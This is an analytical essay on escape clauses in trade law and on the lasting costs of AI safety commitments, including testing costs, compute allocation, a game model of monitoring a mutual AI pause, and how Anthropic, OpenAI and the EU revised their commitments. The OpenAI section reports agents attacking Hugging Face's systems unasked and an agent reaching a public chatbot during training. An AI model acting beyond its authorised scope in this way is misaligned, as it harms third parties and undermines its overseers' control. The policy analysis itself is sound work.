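Trade negotiators put limits on relief for industries whose troubles might last for years. According to *Safeguards*, a guide from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), the WTO's Agreement on Safeguards lets a government protect an injured industry for up to four years, and extend the protection to at most eight. If the protection lasts more than one year, the government must gradually reopen the market. If it lasts more than three, the government must also carry out a mid-term review. Once the protection ends, the government must observe the waiting period described earlier before using it again.

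The drafters expected the industry to change while it had protection. Article 5 of the WTO agreement allows protection only as far as needed to prevent or remedy serious injury and "to facilitate adjustment". Adjustment here means the industry becomes competitive or its workers and capital move elsewhere. Protection that shrinks every year keeps up the pressure to do one or the other. This makes sense for an industry that can modernise within eight years, but not for one whose foreign rivals' prices keep falling.

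The mid-term review helps exporters less than a scheduled review among all the parties would, because the government that wants the protection conducts the review. Other governments still learn about the measure. According to the US International Trade Administration, any member that opens an investigation or imposes a measure must notify a WTO committee, which monitors how members apply the agreement and recommends improvements.

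There is little evidence on how these limits have worked. Strict conditions can lead governments to bypass an escape clause. METI says the original clause's strict requirements were partly responsible for the spread of informal "grey-area" measures. Bown's count of 20 uses covers only the WTO's first five years, before any measure under the agreement could have reached the eight-year limit, so it cannot show whether industries had recovered by the time their protection ended.

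The bar on reuse is the hardest of these limits to defend when high costs last. It deters a false claim only if the party making it may soon need the clause for a real hardship. If A's bad periods are independent, an honest A and a lying A both have a 10 percent chance of needing the clause in the next period. If a bad period is followed by another with probability *p* = 0.8, the honest A has an 80 percent chance and the lying A about a 2 percent chance. So in the short run the bar hardly deters the liar, and most of the burden falls on the party whose hardship is real.

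A bar on using the escape clause in consecutive periods can also make A leave an agreement it would otherwise have stayed in. Without the bar, A would keep paying the price of 7 throughout a long bad spell at *p* = 0.8. If A had to wait one period between uses, it would pay 7 once and then, four times out of five, face another bad period without relief. Tests would cost it 14 in that period, and it would leave.

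The WTO's version is less strict, because the bar begins only after relief that may have lasted for years. If A could use the clause for five periods in a row before a bar applied, about two thirds of its bad spells would end before the relief did. The other third, when A most needs relief, would last longer. EU law makes an exception for short measures. Under its chapter on *Safeguard Measures*, a government may reimpose protection of 180 days or less once a year has passed since it first introduced the measure, as long as it has not protected the same product more than twice in the previous five years. This can help an industry with occasional bad seasons, but the protection is too short for one in steady decline.

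There is still a case for barring repeated use of the escape clause. Without a bar, a developer in lasting hardship could pay its fee every period, never test again, and have little reason to look for cheaper tests. The prospect of a bar gives a developer that can lower its costs a reason to do so quickly while it has relief, but if it can't lower them, the bar only determines when it leaves the agreement.

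## Which costs of AI safety commitments last: testing, safeguards and compute limits

A rule against repeated use of an escape clause does the most harm to a party that cannot lower its costs, so drafters need to know which costs of an AI safety commitment are temporary and which last. Most are a mix of both, so the table divides each cost into a part that falls with experience, a part that recurs, and a part that grows as models and rivals improve. Evaluators have published figures for test runs, but most of the other entries rest on reasoning about the work involved.

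| Cost | Falls with experience | Recurs | Grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation runs | The price of testing a model of a given ability | A full set of runs for every new model | Longer tasks and larger budgets as models improve |
| Expert testers | Time spent learning the procedure | Their work on every new model | Fewer people can judge the harder tasks |
| Release delay | Extra weeks while the first procedures take shape | Weeks lost on every release | The business a rival wins in those weeks once it has caught up |
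| Security | Building protected facilities | Staff and checks all year round | Defences against more capable attackers |
| Compute for safety work | Little | A share of compute every month | The amount behind a fixed share, as total compute grows |
| Lost revenue | Little | Sales forgone while a limit applies | Forgone sales, as the market grows |
| Monitoring a rival | Working out how to inspect | Inspections every month | More inspections as a secret breach gets faster |

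An escape clause suits costs that fall with experience. A developer that has never run a four-month test programme could use six months of relief to hire testers and write procedures, making the duty easier to meet afterwards. Relief helps much less with costs that don't fall with experience, because the next model will need its own tests whether or not the developer skipped the last ones.

### What testing costs

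Testing gets cheaper or more expensive over time depending on which models a developer has to test. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated the cost of running public benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) each model used by the lowest price per token available at the time. The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year. But the cost of running the best model available rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because newer models are larger and reason at greater length before they answer, and the extra computation outweighed the fall in its price.

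The evidence that the cost of a benchmark run has risen at the frontier comes from only a few record-setting models, seven for a benchmark of science questions and five each for mathematics and programming. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that prices fell, but for programming they cannot rule out that there was no fall. The benchmarks also measure general ability, whereas safety tests check for particular dangers. Still, across all models, including cheap ones, they found that the cost of a benchmark run had stayed level or risen.

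The wording of a commitment therefore affects how its cost changes over time. Suppose a round of tests costs $10,000 for today's best model. A developer that must test each new frontier model would pay $90,000 per round in two years if the cost tripled every year, and $3.2 million if it rose by a factor of 18 every year. A developer that only had to run today's tests on a model no better than today's would pay $400 in two years if the price fell by a factor of 5 every year. Agreements on frontier safety cover the newest models, so their parties should expect costs to rise.

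The cost of running these tests is still small for a large developer. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular gave models unusually large budgets for hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an average cost of about $10 per attempt and a maximum below $60, with a limit of 50 million tokens. Irregular's average costs ranged from under $1 for easy tasks to nearly $100 for a few of the hardest. At $10 per attempt, 100 tasks with ten attempts each would cost $10,000.

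Testing with smaller token budgets saves money but can miss dangerous abilities. Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, so each further gain took about twice as many extra tokens as the one before. In July 2026 AISI reported results from several other fields, including software engineering and mathematics, and again warned that tests with fixed budgets can be misleading. On a set of medical questions, however, all models reached their best scores within the standard budget, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*.

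AISI has also used up to 100 million tokens per attempt in a cyber range, a simulated network for a model to attack, and thinks a larger budget would probably improve performance further. Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* quotes AISI's price for a run of that size as roughly $85. An earlier outside estimate, for a different model, was $12,500 because it priced every token at the high rate for text the model writes. A developer pleading hardship could similarly inflate its costs, so an auditor should ask for invoices rather than token counts.

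Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, cost more in total. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), one public leaderboard spent about $40,000 to test nine models on nine benchmarks, or some $4,400 per model. Each test was run only once, but agents' results vary between runs. On one benchmark, an agent's success rate fell from 60 percent in single runs to 25 percent when it had to succeed in all of eight runs. Running every test eight times would cost about $320,000, or $36,000 per model. The cost per model would be less than 0.1 percent of the $50 million to $100 million that Hugging Face gives for training a frontier model.

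Evaluators can save some of this money by running fewer tasks. They can shrink a question-and-answer benchmark by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order, but the best reduction so far for agent benchmarks is a factor of 2 to 3.5. Safety tests may allow even less, because their purpose is to find rare dangerous abilities, and the tasks that add nothing to a ranking might be the ones that reveal them. AISI has released a tool that stops a test once its estimate is precise enough. AISI's *Optimal stopping* presents the tool as a response to tests that are getting longer and more expensive while release cycles leave less time to run them.

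Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found evidence that AI work is not becoming ruinously expensive. It compared the cost of an AI's successful attempts with the cost of paying a person for the same task. For the longest tasks each model could complete half the time, that ratio did not rise across successive frontier models. But a constant ratio still implies a higher bill per task, because better models have to be tested on longer tasks. The Decoder describes a steeper relationship in AISI's data, in which an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on a one-hour task and billions on a one-week task. Redwood's result is in money spent on successful attempts and AISI's is in tokens, but both mean that longer tasks cost more to run.

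Longer tasks also take more of people's time. METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, bases its scale partly on how long human contractors take to do each task. Most of the tasks behind its original scale took them eight hours or less, and the *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that METR must build new tasks as models advance. A week-long task occupies an expert for a week, and a reliable average requires more than one expert. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that limited capacity may lead it to measure a model late or skip it, and more money for tokens would not solve that problem quickly.

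METR does not appear to publish the total cost of an evaluation. When the philosopher Toby Ord asked for cost data, expecting a simple answer, METR told him that the costs were not so easy to state. If an escape clause applies when testing becomes too expensive, the parties will therefore need to agree on how to calculate the cost before anyone can claim that it has risen fivefold.

### Delay, security and lost revenue

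A four-week test delays every release by four weeks. The cost of this delay depends mostly on how close the nearest rival is. A developer that is a year ahead may lose only some early sales, whereas one that is a month ahead may lose customers for good. The delay can therefore become more damaging as rivals catch up, even if the tests get no longer. Better procedures can shorten the tests, but models that are harder to test may need longer ones.

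Security is a lasting cost because a developer builds its protected data centre once but must pay guards and security engineers for as long as the model is worth stealing. Attackers also improve. According to AISI, models now succeed about 60 percent of the time on Irregular's hard hacking tasks, which they had almost never solved before. A developer that promised to protect its model from a capable attacker would have to spend more each year to keep that promise.

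Revenue losses continue for as long as the restriction that causes them. A developer that agrees not to sell a model for certain uses gives up those sales every month, and the loss grows with the market.

### Compute for safety research

A developer that moves chips to safety research takes them from customers or from research that makes its models more capable. Two papers by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, quantify this tradeoff. Both use a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing top human experts in 18 months. At full speed, the developer uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers.

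Total compute in the scenario doubles every six months, and a fixed share of it, such as 5 percent, doubles too. A promise of a fixed amount soon becomes a small part of the total. In 2023, OpenAI promised to spend, over four years, 20 percent of the compute it had secured so far on aligning superintelligent AI. If its compute doubled every six months, as in the scenario, that much capacity would be less than 0.1 percent of its total after four years.

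The first of these papers, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), compares taking compute for safety research from customers with taking it from capability research. Taking it from customers reduces their service now but doesn't delay new models. Taking it from capability research preserves customers' share, but they wait longer for better models and for the compute that the developer will free once it has finished developing them. The better source depends on how much of that freed compute could serve customers. In the main scenario, the compute should come from customers if they would get more than 63.5 percent of all compute afterwards. According to one frontier developer's accounts for 2026, at least 73 percent of its compute spending is for uses other than serving paying customers. When research has that much compute, taking some of it delays progress less,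 and Gan finds that research is then the better source.

In the main scenario, customers give up 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months of average service. If the developer uses most of the freed compute early, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent at full speed to 51 percent. If the probability at full speed is 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. Safety knowledge gained early protects every later model, so the developer should reduce services more at the start.

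*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) examines a policy in which a developer first puts all its compute into safety research and then follows its original development path. A developer that starts that path a year late has four times as much compute, so it can keep to the original pace with one eighth of its compute instead of half. Under one version of the policy, customers lose all the service they would have had in the first two years, but only 13 percent of the value of five years of service. If safety research is as productive as the scenario suggests, the version with the smallest loss devotes seven and a half months to safety research and loses 4.1 percent of the five-year value.

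An agreement can make the burden of safety research temporary by requiring the work first, rather than setting a permanent minimum share. Even then, an escape clause would be unsuitable, because the developer would most want relief in the first months, when it earns least and does the research that protects everything later. The percentages are only illustrative because they rest on the AI Futures Project's judgments, and Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

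### A pause that gets more expensive to monitor

The cost of restraint by one country alone grows as others catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers a leading state and a follower six months behind it. If the leader pauses alone, the follower catches up after 12 months. Slower development by the leader can also increase the overall risk. A monthly limit on risk lowers the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent, but raises the chance that either state causes a catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent. The limit slows the leader most when models are most dangerous, which gives the follower time to develop its own dangerous models alongside the leader's.

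A mutual pause avoids this problem but creates a lasting disadvantage for the leader. Suppose the two states agree to stop capability research for 36 months and continue safety research. Neither trains stronger models, so the visible gap stays the same, but both keep installing chips. If compute doubles every six months and research speed grows with the square root of compute, the follower could do its own research twice as fast a year into the pause as at the start. The later it begins a secret programme, the less time it would need to catch the leader.

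The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning that it picks up what the leader has already discovered. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows. If the follower's own research has a constant speed *a*, diffusion closes a share *δ* of the gap each month, and the gap starts at *G*, the follower catches a halted leader after

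ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ* months.

If diffusion initially supplies about four fifths of the follower's progress, the catch-up time is roughly twice the original lead. Gan takes the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, then lets the follower's research accelerate as compute grows and models improve. With that acceleration, the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.74 months after two years.

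The response window is the time a party has to detect and answer a rival's secret breach before the breach succeeds. In Gan, the breach succeeds once the follower overtakes the frozen leader. If the leader can restart at once, its response window equals the follower's catch-up time, so the window shrinks by more than half in two years even though neither side has visibly advanced.

### The least and the most monitoring the states can accept

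To find out how much monitoring the pause needs, Gan gives each state four possible payoffs. Survival is worth 1 and strategic control is worth another 4, which the states expect to share equally unless one breaches and the other does not respond. The probability of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a state's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2.

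| Outcome for a state | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both states pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It breaches the pause and the other does not respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both states race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both states would advance. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower accepts, both states pay for the monitoring, and each then decides whether to pause or to advance in secret.

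Let *m* be the rate at which monitoring would detect a breach, in findings per month, and *w* the response window in months. A breach then escapes detection throughout the window with probability e^(−*mw*). If the other state detects it in time, that state restarts its own programme, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. The breaching state therefore gets 3.2 if it escapes detection and 1.0 if it does not. It keeps the agreement if

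3.2 × e^(−*mw*) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−*mw*)) ≤ 2.5.

The cost of monitoring does not appear because the state has paid it either way. Subtracting 1.0 from both sides leaves 2.2 × e^(−*mw*) ≤ 1.5, so *mw* must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. Gan calls this number the breakout temptation. It rises with the payoff from a successful breach and falls with the payoff from cooperation. The minimum level of monitoring is the temptation divided by the response window:

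*m* ≥ 0.383 / *w*.

Each state must also prefer paying for the agreement to racing without one. Cooperation is worth 2.5 and a race 1.0, so a state gains 1.5 from the agreement before it pays for monitoring. If each unit of *m* costs it 27, the most it will accept is the gain from cooperation divided by the unit cost of monitoring:

*m* ≤ 1.5 / 27 = 0.0556.

Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383 / 0.0556, or 6.89 months, which is the critical window. If the window is shorter, enough monitoring to deter a breach would cost more than the agreement is worth.

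| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (findings per month) | Payoff from cooperation after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. Gan calls month 18.9 the last supportable review date, the last date on which both states would still accept the agreement and keep it. At month 24, monitoring could still deter a breach, but each state would get 0.699 from the agreement and 1.0 from a race, so neither would accept it.

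An escape clause offers little help with this cost, which keeps rising because each month of the pause needs more monitoring than the one before. A state that suspended inspections for six months would resume them at a higher cost, and its rival could have breached the pause unseen in the meantime.

At month 0, the minimum monitoring needed to deter a breach detects one within the window only 32 percent of the time. A breach would be unprofitable on average, but one that happened anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. To reduce that chance to 10 percent, the states would need about 0.19 findings per month, more than three times what either would pay for. A government that feared a single successful breach more than the payoffs imply would not feel safe in such an agreement.

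### What moves the last supportable date

| Change to the main example | Last supportable review date |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| A state needs one month to restart | Month 14.8 |
| A state needs two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| Both states do the same verified safety research | Month 25.5 |

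Halving the cost of monitoring halves the critical window, to 3.45 months. The end of the pause then determines the date, month 31.8. After month 31.8, the follower would need more time to catch up than remains in the pause, so the leader would restart on schedule first and the game no longer applies. Doubling the cost raises the critical window to 13.79 months, which is more than the states have even on the first day.

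Matched safety research makes cooperation more valuable. In the main example, the follower learns about safety at half the leader's rate. If the agreement commits the follower to the leader's level of safety research, the simulated probability of catastrophe during and after a 36-month pause falls by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 percent. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10 percent risk in the payoffs, which raises the value of cooperation from about 2.5 to 2.6. This makes a breach less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, and the critical window falls to 5.44 months. Inspecting safety research adds to the cost of monitoring, but the date still improves if the unit cost rises by less than 27 percent.

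Agreements between near-equal rivals are harder to sustain. A follower that has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind relies on its own research rather than diffusion, so it doesn't slow down as it gets closer. At the start of the pause, it catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. No agreement can be sustained at the original cost of monitoring, though one could begin at half that cost.

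If the two states are also equal in capability, a secret advance puts one ahead immediately, and no amount of monitoring can prevent that. An agreement can then hold only if a small lead is worth little. If a breach succeeds only after gaining as much capability as 12 months of full-speed development would produce at the start, the last supportable date is month 12.4. If six months' worth is enough, no date is supportable.

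The last supportable date also depends on what the states expect from a race. In the main example, each expects half of the strategic control. If the leader expects 55 percent, the follower gains less from cooperation and has more reason to breach, so the date falls to month 10.8. At 60 percent, it falls to month 2.9. A pause between unequal powers might therefore be harder to sustain than the long response window suggests.

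### How much the dates can bear

*Agreements Have a Clock* is a preprint. Gan used AI software to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, then checked the output. Readers can verify the two limits on monitoring by hand, but the finding that catch-up time falls depends on the simulation. The inputs are hypothetical. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values of survival and strategic control, and the unit cost of 27 is not taken from a real inspection regime.

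The results depend heavily on the assumed risks. The payoffs are based on a 40 percent chance that a race ends in catastrophe, whereas the simulation uses 80 percent. At 80 percent, racing is so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breach, so its threat to restart is not credible. Safety research gradually makes a race less deadly, and the threat becomes credible at month 6.1, so an agreement can be sustained only from then until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, the threat is credible from the start, but the states gain so little from cooperation that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

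The definition of a successful breach is also questionable. If the follower breached on the first day and the leader did nothing for 36 months, the follower would overtake it, but the leader would still be the first to build AI that surpasses top human experts, at month 39.6. Calling this breach successful therefore assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a state could use it for a cyberattack or a military advantage. If only the final result counted, the breach would not be decisive, and the follower's catch-up time would be the wrong measure of the response window.

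The main example also gives the follower a fixed response window of 12 months if the leader breaches. If that window shrinks too as compute grows, the last supportable date could move from month 18.9 to month 12.4. The cost of monitoring includes only the resources spent on it, not the secrets a state may expose by letting inspectors in. The analysis also assumes that every finding is public and true, so no state restarts because of a false alarm.

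The direction of the result is more robust than the dates. In every case Gan tests that starts with a window, the window is shorter after 24 months, because the follower has more chips and the same distance to cover. A pause that also limited the number of chips would presumably slow this shortening, while a cap on training runs alone would not.

The game covers one review period at a time, so it can't show whether two states that anticipated month 18.9 would agree on cheaper monitoring, end the pause early or prepare a secret programme in advance. Gan suggests that repeated renewals could make cooperation easier, because states would have more to lose from a breach, but leaves renewal and renegotiation out of the model.

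## How existing AI commitments have been loosened, delayed and rewritten

AI companies and governments have already changed many of their safety commitments, which provides some evidence of what they do when a commitment becomes burdensome. Much of this evidence comes from the companies' own accounts of their decisions. Several of the commitments allow some form of relief, but none has an escape clause like those in trade agreements, which both require a party to give something up in return for relief and set a date when the full obligation returns.

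| Commitment | What allows relief? | Who decides? | What does relief cost? | Does the obligation return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety policy, October 2024 to February 2026 | A rival reaches a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic | Admitting the overall risk and pressing for regulation | No date set |
| Anthropic's safety policy since February 2026 | Anthropic no longer has a significant lead | Anthropic | Publishing its reasons and, in some cases, getting board approval | Only if it regains the lead |
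| OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | Acknowledging the change publicly | No date set |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | No relief terms, but each company sets its own risk thresholds | Each company | Nothing | No date set |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | A company revises its own safety framework | The company, under a regulator's supervision | Explaining the change to the regulator | The legal duty behind the code continues |
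| EU duties for high-risk AI | New legislation | EU lawmakers | The time it takes to pass a law | Yes, on later dates |
| White House accord, 2026 | No relief terms, because the accord is voluntary | Each company | Nothing | No date set |

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. The first version defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. When Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, it left the promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards in the policy.

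Both early versions allowed exceptions. The 2023 text let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. A footnote in the 2024 text let it lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate. The footnote was close to an escape clause, but using it required little of Anthropic, and nothing obliged the company to restore the safeguards later.

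Anthropic does not appear to have used either exception. Instead, it changed the policy itself, at first in small ways. The 2023 version required a full round of tests at least every three months, and Anthropic (2026) admits on its policy page that it finished one round three days late. The next version extended the interval to six months, because the company had found that the shorter one made its teams test often rather than thoroughly. Anthropic evidently expected the same problem in every round, so it changed the rule permanently rather than allowing a few days' grace, which would have been enough for a one-off rush.

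In May 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its next security standard had to stop. Eight days later, it began applying the standard to a model. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people using unguarded models and that few employees were capable of stealing one. This may be right, but a company that relaxes a requirement days before it takes effect will struggle to show that convenience played no part.

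The February 2026 rewrite went much further. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry, which include the strongest safeguards. It says of these recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

A promise to delay survives in an appendix on competitors that first appeared in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). As the appendix stands in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the promise applies in two situations:

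- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic will delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

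A model counts as "highly capable" only if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably doubled the pace of AI progress. The old promise covered any model that needed better safeguards than Anthropic had.

In the first situation, the duty to delay applies to a company far ahead of its rivals, which loses little by waiting, but lapses for a company level with them, which could lose a great deal. The duty may rarely apply, because the leading American developers are so close together.

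Some duties are as strict as before or stricter. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its current protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its rivals do. It also publishes a report every three to six months on its models' risks and whether the benefits justify them. If it defends a decision mainly by arguing that rivals create much of the risk anyway, the report must be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no shares in the company. It must also publish what it knows about its rivals' safeguards and what it has done to encourage regulation. These requirements make it more awkward for Anthropic to relax its commitments, though it still decides whether to do so.

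### Did a lasting cost cause the rewrite?

Anthropic's explanation for the rewrite resembles the argument that lasting costs weaken escape clauses. Anthropic describes a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. That cost lasts as long as rivals continue, so temporarily suspending the safeguards would not have solved the problem.

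Anthropic adds that the situation "has not yet arisen", so it rewrote the promise because it expected a lasting burden. This timing complicates this reading but is still consistent with the theory, since a party that expects lasting hardship has good reason to change its obligations in advance, while it can do so without admitting that it is already struggling.

Anthropic also had reasons for the rewrite that were unrelated to its rivals' pace. Two weeks earlier, it reported that its newest model had not crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". GovAI's account of the rewrite includes the related worry that thresholds with burdensome consequences discourage a company from declaring that it has crossed them. This is a problem of private information, since the company both runs the tests and faces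 the consequences of an unwelcome result. Anthropic may also have been unable to build some of the strongest safeguards. It now plans "moonshot" research into protecting its models from the world's best-resourced attackers, which suggests that it did not know how to do so.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, sees the rewrite as abandoning earlier commitments, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous, and treats this as a matter of trust. Competition explains the rewrite better than it excuses it, because Anthropic already had rivals in 2023 and anticipated one with weaker safeguards in its 2024 footnote. A state could not leave a treaty by citing a fundamental change of circumstances that it had foreseen.

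Anthropic's actions and stated reasons fit the lasting-cost reading, but they don't prove it, because a company that simply wanted more freedom could have written the same explanation.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

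The requirement to stay more protective than the rival prevents OpenAI from dropping its safeguards entirely, but it ties the minimum to the least careful developer. If that developer has almost no safeguards, OpenAI needs only slightly stronger ones. While Anthropic's footnote was also in force, a careless release by a third company could have given both companies grounds to relax their commitments.

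The event that allows relief may also be irreversible. If the rival publishes its model's weights, people will keep copies, and the condition for relief will remain true indefinitely. The clause has no time limit, so OpenAI would have to decide for itself to restore the old safeguards.

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test, although nobody had asked them to. Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework as its unreleased model Astra approached the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had met that threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

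OpenAI therefore declared that it had crossed a threshold requiring stronger safeguards, which shows that companies do not always avoid such declarations. But the attack had already attracted wide attention, so OpenAI may have had more to lose from denying the danger than a company usually would.

OpenAI has since added requirements. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes training frontier models without live internet access, monitoring every internal deployment that uses tools, and demanding stronger evidence that a model behaves as intended. OpenAI acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases. Constantin puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 percent. That overhead continues for as long as the models run, so a rival without the monitoring would have a lasting advantage. If the rewritten framework keeps the clause about rivals, OpenAI will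 have more reason to use it than in 2025.

### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, both companies also paused or delayed some work that their commitments allowed, which is the opposite of using an escape clause.

OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. It later suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. In one of the incidents behind these decisions, an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI said that the suspension hurt its competitive position, and that it accepted this without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards.

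No particular incident prompted Anthropic to postpone pretraining, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that small-scale internal research continued during the delay, so the company did not lose six full weeks of progress.

The delay shows that competition had not ruled out all restraint. In the same year that Anthropic withdrew an open-ended promise to pause, it accepted a delay of at least six weeks. The main difference may be that Anthropic decides when the delay ends, whereas a pause under the old promise would have lasted until the required safeguards were ready.

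Anthropic had no obligation to anyone to delay, so no one else can insist that the delay continue. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate, even if its policy does not require it, which leaves it equally free to end such a pause.

A delay of fixed length can still mean losing more progress as development speeds up. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, stopping all work for six weeks would lose as much progress as stopping for 12 weeks would have the year before.

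Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay, which suggests that a short pause need not alarm a company's shareholders. The rise may have had little to do with it, though, because the essay announcing the delay also described how the company was replacing outside software with its own, news that pushed down the shares of several software companies.

Anthropic is also trying out a restriction that would apply to each new model that advances the frontier. For 14 days after it finishes training such a model, the company will not use it in research to make the next generation more capable, though it can still use it for safety and security research. This is meant to give researchers time to study each model before using it to help build its successor.

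Amodei wants a law that would make this waiting period 60 to 90 days and let an agency extend it. If a company produced such a model every six months, its newest model would be unavailable for that research between a third and half of the time. That would be a lasting burden, and Mynavi News's description of the proposal doesn't mention any way to shorten the wait for a company in difficulty.

### Commitments made jointly or to a regulator

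Sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and others joined later. Each promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. The commitments have no relief terms and no outside judge, but a company hardly needs relief terms if it can raise its own thresholds. Anthropic, one of the signatories, arguably did something similar when it changed its strongest safeguards from promises to recommendations.

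The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also relies on frameworks that companies write for themselves, but it is backed by law. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, and signing the code is a voluntary way to show that they comply. A signatory must reassess its framework at least every 12 months and send any changes to the EU's AI Office with an explanation. A company that loosens its framework too far, or leaves the code, is still bound by the act. The European Commission can fine a company that breaks this part of the act up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

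The 12-month reassessment is a scheduled review of each company's framework. The act sets no date for reviewing the code as a whole, but directs the AI Office to encourage a review, especially as technical standards emerge.

The EU has also delayed some of the AI Act's requirements. Those for high-risk systems, such as systems that screen job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. Legislation adopted in 2026 moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. A main reason was that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. That problem should pass, so a delay with a known end is a sensible remedy. The delay also applied to every company, so none had to prove hardship. But lawmakers can postpone the requirements again, and companies that expect this have less reason to prepare.

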